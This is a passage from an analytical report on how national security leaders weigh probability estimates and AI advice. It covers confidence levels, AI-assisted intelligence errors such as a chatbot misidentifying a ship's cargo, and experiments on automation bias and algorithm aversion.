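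Their other experiment studied the people who make estimates. The 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms. Friedman and colleagues converted both kinds of answer to the same set of values so they could compare them.

This time, officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. Other ways of converting the words to probabilities narrowed the gap, to as little as 6%. Officials who used percentages chose more extreme probabilities, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference in scores. In the more accurate half of each group, Friedman and colleagues found no significant harm from using numbers.

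Training can reduce this overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Overall, the experiments support giving leaders numbers, provided that the people or models producing them have proven accurate.

### Why confidence levels confuse readers

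A probability is incomplete without some account of what supports it. Two advisers may both put a candidate's chance of winning at 50%, one because a careful study shows an even race and the other because they know nothing about it. Leaders need to know how well supported an estimate is, which is called analytic confidence. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that expert knowledge can do harm if it gives leaders unwarranted confidence.

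American analysts usually describe their confidence as high, moderate or low. Under Directive 203, they may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. This rule has not made the difference between confidence and probability clear. In 2024 ODNI released a paper from the National Intelligence University, a government college for intelligence staff, that describes years of confusion about what confidence levels mean.

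After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence". A 2007 directive then required agencies to state their confidence but did not define the term. All the agencies considered the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 officials began moving probability and confidence into separate sentences. The agencies were still revising their guidance at the end of 2018. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports, so leaders learned very little from the rating.

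According to the university's paper, people confuse probability with confidence because the two do overlap. Better evidence can make an analyst more certain that something is true, and it also gives the estimate a better basis. The paper therefore calls it nonsensical to report with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow.

It can make sense to give a judgement a high probability but hold it with low confidence. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, mostly because they thought Syria could have no other reason to build it. But Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that he had only low confidence, because the agency could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided that he could not justify a strike on that basis, and Israel destroyed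 the reactor later that year.

A single label can also hide why agencies disagree. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Their joint report gave no probability for this judgment, so readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely, or just as likely but had weaker evidence for it.

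### Three parts of analytic confidence

In a later article, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single label with separate statements about the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the likely effect of new information.

The reliability of the evidence is how far the estimate depends on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor may think a patient is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it, or because the patient repeatedly tested negative. The probability may be the same, but only the test results are evidence about this patient in particular. Such evidence matters especially when a leader has to justify harming someone.

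The range of reasonable opinion is how much well-informed people could disagree. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. Climate scientists, for example, use detailed models and still reach different estimates of warming. The range can also be narrow when the evidence is poor, because everyone shares the same assumption. This was part of the reason the intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had weapons programmes.

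The effect of new information is how much the estimate could change if the leader waited. Suppose two assessments both give a 60% chance of an attack. In the first case, an informant will report tomorrow, and the report is equally likely to move the estimate to 90% or 30%. In the second, the best available source could move it only to 62% or 58%. Waiting a day may be very valuable in the first case and almost worthless in the second. In both cases, the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely they are, must average 60%, because an analyst who expected them to average 70% should already be saying 70%.

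Officials seem able to use these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals three short scenarios and varied the probability and each part of confidence independently. Each part affected the participants' judgments. Telling them that further investigation could change the estimate affected their willingness to wait at least twice as much as their other answers. All the Norwegian officers and analysts whom Isaksen and McNaught interviewed wanted to know whether collecting more intelligence could change a decision, and the officers found the existing confidence levels opaque.

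### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send soldiers into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living. The leader of the CIA team put the probability as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%, most people said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". By most accounts he settled on 50-50, though KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) includes a clip of Obama calling it "a 55-45 situation" a week after the raid. The soldiers found and killed bin Laden, but one success could not show which estimate had been best.

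Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the range of estimates implied a single probability. If a leader finds 40% and 80% equally believable, the overall probability is 60%, just as the chance of drawing a red marble is 60% when choosing at random between an urn with 40% red marbles and one with 80%. If the higher estimate is twice as credible, the probability is 67%. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above Obama's 50%. The lowest estimate came from a team assigned to question the evidence, so it arguably deserved less weight. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%.

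Obama may have lowered his estimate out of caution. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, notes that Obama knew how a failed mission to rescue American hostages in Tehran had damaged Jimmy Carter. Friedman and Zeckhauser think a leader should consider such dangers when weighing the consequences, but not when estimating the probability, because otherwise the same fear affects the decision twice.

Averaging works only if the advisers have seen roughly the same evidence, as they apparently had in this case. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both initially put the chance of war at 5%. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but a leader who knows both facts should go higher than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, the probability is about 84%. The starting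 odds were 1 to 19. The imports multiplied them by about 8.1 and the exercises by about 12.7, which gives odds of roughly 5.4 to 1.

The spread was still useful because it led Obama to ask why his advisers disagreed. Morell answered that they had all seen the same intelligence. The counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after recent successes, whereas he had worked on intelligence about Iraq's weapons and distrusted circumstantial evidence. A single figure of 69% would have hidden this disagreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote in 2014 that leaders should get one probability and a statement of how far new information could move it. They included the range of opinion in their later scheme, accepting that disagreement can also matter for the ethics and politics of a decision.

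Obama's timing seems to have depended on whether waiting would produce new information. When officials first told him about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to find other ways of identifying the people inside. By the following spring they had tried the practical options without getting a conclusive answer, and each week of waiting increased the risk that the occupants would leave. The evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed, but there was little more to learn by waiting. At al-Kibar the analysts had been more certain, yet Bush had time to keep watching because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

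### When an AI model produces the estimate

An AI model changes the dispute over numbers because it can always supply one. Kent describes how officials used to press analysts for estimates they had no basis for making. Analysts might give in, but readers could tell from their reluctance that they knew little, whereas a model's figure comes with no such warning. Operators can allow the model to answer that it has no useful basis for odds, but they would need to check that it does so on the right questions.

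Some objections to giving policymakers numerical probabilities are weaker when the numbers come from an AI model. A model has no career to protect, so it has no reason to move its estimate towards 50% for fear of blame, although the official who passes on the estimate might. A model can also give a separate probability for each condition that a plan depends on. This would make it easier to notice, for example, that two independent conditions with probabilities of 65% and 80% have only a 52% chance of both being met.

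False precision is still a problem, but a ministry can measure it by rounding the model's past forecasts and rescoring them, as the tournament researchers did with human forecasts. If rounding forecasts such as "63%" to "65%" or "60%" leaves the Brier score unchanged, the last digit added no accuracy and staff can drop it. Coarser rounding could reduce the accuracy of the best AI forecasters, as it did for superforecasters.

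A model will also state a confidence level if asked, but the words "high confidence" are generated like the rest of its answer and do not show that anything was checked. Each part of Friedman and Zeckhauser's scheme gives staff something more specific to test.

A model's report on its evidence is fairly credible because people can check much of it. The model can list the documents it used, with their dates and origins, and point out if four of them repeat one informant. It is a poor judge of how much its estimate depends on those documents rather than on its training. Staff can investigate this by rerunning the question with each document removed in turn, and then with all of them removed, although this won't reveal whether an informant lied. If a 60% estimate falls to 20% without one report, the leader is relying heavily on one source. If it stays near 60% with no documents, the estimate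 may be little more than the model's prior assumption, or the documents may support opposite conclusions and cancel out.

A single model is least credible when it reports the range of reasonable opinion. It can write persuasive cases for both 40% and 80% in seconds, even if nobody holds either view. When Morell said 60%, Obama could ask him why and hear about his experience with Iraq. If a model gives 60% in one run and 80% in the next, the difference may be due only to the random choice of a word. A model can usefully summarise disagreements among real experts, but somebody has to obtain their assessments first.

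Before the outcome is known, staff can test a model's predictions of how new information would change its estimates. Suppose a model puts the chance of an invasion at 60%. It predicts that this figure would rise to 85% if a surveillance flight found bridging equipment near the border, and fall to 45% if the flight found none. It also puts the chance of finding the equipment at 70%. These figures are inconsistent, because the last three imply a current estimate of 73% (0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 45%), not 60%. After the flight, staff can also check whether the model's estimate changes by as much as it predicted.

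Passing these tests would make the model's answer more believable, but the answer would still depend on what the government can find out in time. Someone would have to tell the model whether an aircraft is available and whether the flight would alert the enemy. In 2011 the CIA's own officers knew the crucial fact about timing, which was that the agency had run out of practical ways to identify the people in the compound.

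## How an AI answer becomes an official briefing

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after discovering that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN made the incident public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

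### The Chinese ship

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, from government databases, and produced the answer that the ship was carrying nuclear components.

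The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Commanders treated it like any other report and began to plan an interception. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked into the report more closely only at that point, and learned that AI had helped to produce it.

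One source said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and China might only have protested if its ship had been boarded. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would probably have caused at least a serious diplomatic incident. But the people who approved the operation could not have known how China would respond.

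CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. It is also unclear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot and how officials found the mistake (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*).

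These gaps make it hard to say what would prevent a similar error. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, but the chatbot may instead have misread an entry in the manifest or drawn a bad inference from accurate intercepts. Officials may have caught the error through a routine check, or because one person happened to be suspicious. If they caught it by luck, a similar error could easily get through next time. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

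The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, AFP in The Straits Times, 2026). Within days, three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations (*Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, IANS, 2026). In October, the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on President Trump's own use of AI to inform military operations (*Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, Wilkinson, 2026).

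China's state-run Global Times published comments from Chinese analysts but no government statement. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI's advantages become risks when speed takes precedence over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

American military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking the systems' output, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable and reliable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgment when using them. But in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". An analyst under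 pressure to work faster may see a second check of a manifest as one of those barriers.

### How doubts and sources disappear

A claim's provenance is the record of which sources, models and people produced it. The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but the commanders who received the finished report apparently did not, so they lacked the fact that would have given them the most reason to check.

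Doubts can disappear in the same way, even if nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a chatbot reports that a manifest lists a very strong steel used in aircraft parts and also in centrifuges for enriching uranium. A summary might shorten this to "steel suitable for uranium centrifuges". The next version might mention "centrifuge materials", and the last "components for a nuclear weapons programme". Each version is close to the one before, but the manifest gives very little support for the last. If each rewrite has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, the chance that it survives four rewrites is only 41% (0.8⁴).

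Officials did much the same in 2002, when "could produce" became "confirms" in the British government's papers on Iraq. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies war games at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

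AI also makes a report's format much poorer evidence that anyone has done the work behind it. An analyst once had to do some work to produce a report with the usual headings, source descriptions and careful phrasing, and readers could take a badly written draft as a sign that its author had not understood the subject. A language model can produce the same format in seconds from a weak finding. Readers who have trusted such reports for years may not adjust. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis of the ship's cargo look like a conventional intelligence product.

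Readers need to know where a claim came from to judge how likely it is to be true. Suppose a chatbot recognises every cargo of nuclear components but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent cargoes. If an analyst runs it on all the ships in a region, and 1 in 10,000 carries such components, there will be about ten false alarms for each real case, so a flagged ship has only a 9% chance of carrying them. If the analyst instead asks about one ship because an informant's tip has already raised the chance to 1 in 100, the same answer raises it to about 91%. The two reports could be identical, and a commander who doesn't know why the analyst asked can't tell which probability applies.

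An unlabelled AI error can also be mistaken for evidence later. If nobody had challenged the report on the ship, it might have entered a database that other analysts' chatbots search. A second chatbot could then have found an official report that the ship carried nuclear components and presented it as confirmation of the first chatbot's mistake. To prevent this, someone has to withdraw the false report and trace everything that relied on it. Tracing is possible only if each later report lists its sources.

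### The strike on the school at Minab

A different failure of provenance preceded an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, on the first day of the war in late February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval site, and the American military still listed it that way.

An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst's tool wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and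 still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The military used AI on a large scale that day. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software produced hundreds of sets of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

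AI's role in the school strike is much less clear. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. This explains how a school could appear on a list of military targets, but not whether Maven or Claude proposed it or officers had already selected it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human error.

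The record of the missed note supports them, since a person planning strikes from the same database could have made the same mistake without AI. But AI may still have made the mistake harder to catch. A planner may have time to look up ten targets on a public map, but not 100. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it used an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target.

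According to Keating, who cites a Bloomberg report from September, Palantir has since changed its software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could have saved the school only if the software had access to the 2019 note, a recent image or an outside source. If it had only the same outdated entry to review, it would probably have reached the same conclusion again, as the staff who reviewed the building did. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person.

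The two cases therefore need partly different remedies. At Minab, a correct human observation never reached the database, and better-connected software might have delivered it. In the ship incident, a chatbot with access to several sources reached a false conclusion, so connecting it to more databases would not necessarily have helped.

### Why a human decision at the end is not enough

People made the final decisions in both cases, as official policy generally requires. Keating contrasts the ship incident with the case many people have in mind when they call for a "human in the loop". In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computerised warning of an American missile launch, judged it false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Petrov knew that the warning came from a machine and could fail as machines do, whereas the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship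 had a report that looked like a colleague's work.

Keating calls the ship incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the commanders less well, because they can't have trusted a machine too much if they didn't know one was involved. They relied on the normal procedures for intelligence reports, which had not stopped the error. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would have done little unless someone had also told them when to be sceptical.

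A person's approval reduces the risk only if that person can notice the AI system's errors. Suppose the system makes a serious error in 1% of its assessments. If a reviewer with separate evidence catches nine out of ten errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls to 0.1%. If the reviewer sees only a summary, a map and a list of options that the same system prepared, all three may contain the same error. The rate may then stay close to 1%, even though the leader is free to choose among the options.

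Time also limits what officers can check. If 1,000 recommendations arrive in a day and ten officers are on duty at every hour, an officer has about 14 minutes for each one. That may be enough to compare coordinates with a photograph, but not to find out why a database lists a building as a naval facility. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control when AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Keating also cites a report by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time.

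### The US–China statement on nuclear weapons

The same problem limits the best-known international commitment on AI and nuclear war. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses the most obvious danger, a machine with the authority to launch, but it is not binding and does not cover how AI may shape what a president knows when deciding.

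In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), who led the Pentagon's early AI work, welcomes the agreement but argues that it draws attention away from this less visible risk. He wrote that he had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures. He is concerned about the sensing and warning systems around the launch decision, and about the chatbots that staff use to prepare analysis. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many more feed information into them. An error in one could spread through the others and give leaders false confidence in their picture of a crisis, which they might not even know AI had shaped.

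Some earlier diplomatic language went further. In a 2022 United Nations paper, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, though the paper did not mention AI. Shanahan recalls that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version did not refer to nuclear weapons.

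The word "informing" would extend human control to the preparation of briefings, but that might not be enough. A human analyst chose the question about the Chinese ship, accepted the answer and circulated the report. A government could reasonably have described this as human control and involvement, although nobody had checked the central claim. A useful commitment would have to specify what the person must check.

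Shanahan accepts that AI could also make nuclear decisions safer, for example by improving early warning, and that some of its effects may not differ much from those of older technology. He proposes investigating, before a crisis, where AI influences nuclear decisions, and telling senior civilian and military leaders about its most likely and most dangerous effects. A president with minutes to respond to a missile warning will have no time to trace those effects.

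### When leaders should be told that AI was used

Shanahan also wants American leaders to require that assessments supporting options for using nuclear weapons explicitly disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. He wrote in 2025 that language models were still too brittle and opaque for such work. They have improved greatly since then, but a leader still needs to know where a judgment came from to give it the right weight, even when the model is good.

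A rule that staff must always disclose AI use is easy to understand and gives them little excuse for not complying. But AI is becoming part of ordinary office work. If analysts use it to search, translate and edit, almost every briefing will carry the same "AI-assisted" label, and leaders will stop noticing it. The label also wouldn't show whether AI had corrected a spelling mistake or invented a cargo. It may lead some readers to reject a sound assessment, which would give analysts a reason to conceal their use of AI.

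If staff disclose AI use only on request, leaders have to suspect something before they can learn the fact that might make them suspicious. In the ship incident, aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that AI had been used. Asking is still useful for getting more detail, if staff have kept a record they can answer from.

For a short briefing, the most useful rule is to disclose AI use when the judgment depends on it. Staff can test this by asking whether the conclusion would change if the AI's contribution were wrong. The whole reason for boarding the ship depended on the chatbot's identification of the cargo, which was wrong, so staff should have told the commanders in the first line that the identification came from a chatbot. An error in the report's layout would not have mattered. AI rewriting is harder to classify because it can remove a caveat that the conclusion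 needs. An analyst would have to compare the new version with the original before treating the rewriting as mere formatting.

AI that only selects documents can affect a briefing as much as AI that writes part of it. If a search tool ranks 10,000 reports and an analyst reads only the first 20, the analyst may miss a report that would have changed the conclusion. The analyst may not realise this, and may know even less about AI used in a distant sensor or another agency's database. The people who produce the information therefore need to record every significant use of AI and pass the record on, even when the analyst expects to leave it out of the leader's summary. The detailed sourcing rules can require this without filling the summary with labels.

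The disclosure should also identify which part of the judgment came from AI and what people have done to check it. For the ship, it could have read: "A chatbot identified the cargo, and nobody has compared its answer with the manifest." A commander who read that before launching aircraft would have known whom to call and what to ask.

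## When people trust machine advice too much or too little

In the 1990s, psychologists were already studying how people use machine advice in aircraft cockpits. Their experiments, which included very few leaders, show that the same person can follow a machine too readily in one situation and ignore it too readily in another.

### Two errors of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when a minister orders an evacuation on a false AI warning even though the embassy reports that all is calm. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a minister overlooks a cable about troops surrounding the palace because an AI tool that scans diplomatic cables flagged nothing.

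In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

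Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about six when it failed. The aid would do more harm than good only if mistakes on the events where it failed were at least 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary mistakes (11.18 / 6.19). That tradeoff is good in routine work, but a false warning of a missile attack could do far more harm than thousands of small mistakes.

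The students did not trust the aid especially highly. On average they guessed that it was right 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time. They still relied on it too much, often acting without checking the gauges. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Asking leaders how they would treat AI advice may therefore reveal little about what they would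 do.

### Why people sometimes reject better advice

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people can also trust a model too little. Their participants could earn money by relying on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

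Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) then reported a preference for machine advice in *Algorithm Appreciation*. When people made estimates, such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, they relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on the same advice when they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts in their work relied less on the algorithm's advice than the public did, and this made them less accurate.

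These results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the machine fail, whereas Logg's mostly had no reason to doubt it. People also seem to defend their own judgments more than other people's. A minister may therefore reject a model's forecast if she knows the country well or if a model's error has embarrassed her before, but accept one too easily on an unfamiliar subject. Busy people may also trust a machine too much because they don't look at the contrary evidence at all, as the flight simulator study suggests.

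Rejecting correct advice from a machine can be as deadly as following wrong advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

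### Experiments with the public and with future officers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

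Participants gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They could therefore measure automation bias directly by checking whether participants changed their answers after wrong AI advice.

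Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people with the strongest backgrounds in AI. If leaders follow the same pattern, a president who has just learned to use a chatbot may be at greater risk than one who has never used one. The evidence is weaker for people who understand AI well, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

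In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

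Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0–21.3%). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Cadets still followed about one wrong recommendation in 12, on a task where they could see the right answer.

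Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful because they counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have included correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of these as rejections. If the cadets really rejected the advice in all 229, their first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the trials with correct advice, far worse than guessing. They had got 77% right during practice. Most of these "rejections" were probably cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

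Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. The "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets' attention to testing, though sensible, would also make them easier to mislead with a false label.

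The study did not test whether training caused the cadets' advantage. Other factors could also have contributed: West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, when people had less experience of AI. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, therefore goes beyond the evidence. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average American service member's. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

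### Sixteen senior British officials

Senior officials in one British exercise were much warier of AI than the participants in these experiments. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes how 16 officials from several departments and agencies discussed a fictitious threat to an election. They received assessments supposedly based on output from an AI system for classifying data. The researchers wanted to know what would make the officials confident enough to act on "AI-enriched intelligence", or intelligence partly or wholly from AI.

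The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they would normally examine intelligence from other sources. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from public or secret sources that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action based on them alone.

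The officials could not judge whether a classifier had been trained on suitable data, but they knew how to ask where an informant got a story, so corroboration gave them something they could question. Corroboration can also greatly change the estimated probability. Suppose officials initially put the chance of foreign interference at 10%, and the AI is nine times as likely to flag interference when it is real as when it is not. The flag raises the probability to 50%. An independent human report of the same strength would then raise it to 90%.

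Officials who knew about AI also led the group discussion during the exercise, and others could not follow parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Participants considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room, and some wanted a briefing beforehand.

Hughes and colleagues recommend basic training for decision-makers and short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings. They present the training partly as a way to build trust in assessments that use AI, which is the right aim only if leaders trust those assessments too little. Hughes and colleagues also expect leaders to ask for less assurance as they grow used to AI, but familiarity does not make a model more accurate.

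Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching them. No comparison group received the same intelligence from a human source, and the exercise did not measure whether the officials' caution led to better decisions. In a real crisis, they might have had less time to ask for corroboration and, like the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship, might not have known that AI was involved.

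This exercise is still closer to the subject than most of the research. There seem to be no controlled experiments on how heads of government use AI advice. Leaders differ from students and cadets in ways that could make them trust the advice either more or less. They often have strong views, which may make them reject advice, but they also depend on summaries of subjects they don't know. Their staff may hesitate to tell them that they have trusted the wrong source.

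### Advisers that can argue

The advisers in the aircraft experiments only gave answers, whereas a language model can also give reasons for its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its normal explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

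Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied people's trust in an AI assistant over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and answered those again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

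In one experiment, participants who got no feedback were about as likely to be persuaded by an assistant with a poor record as by one with a perfect record. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row changed 89% of participants' minds on the final question, compared with 90% for an assistant that had always been right. The participants had been unsure of their original answers to that question, so they were easy to persuade.

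The researchers made persuasion harder in their next experiment, with 420 students. For the last question, they now used one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

| Assistant's first four answers | Students who received feedback | Students who did not |
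|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so students without feedback showed no sign of learning which assistant to trust. This is a problem for leaders, who may not find out for years, if ever, whether a strategic assessment was right.

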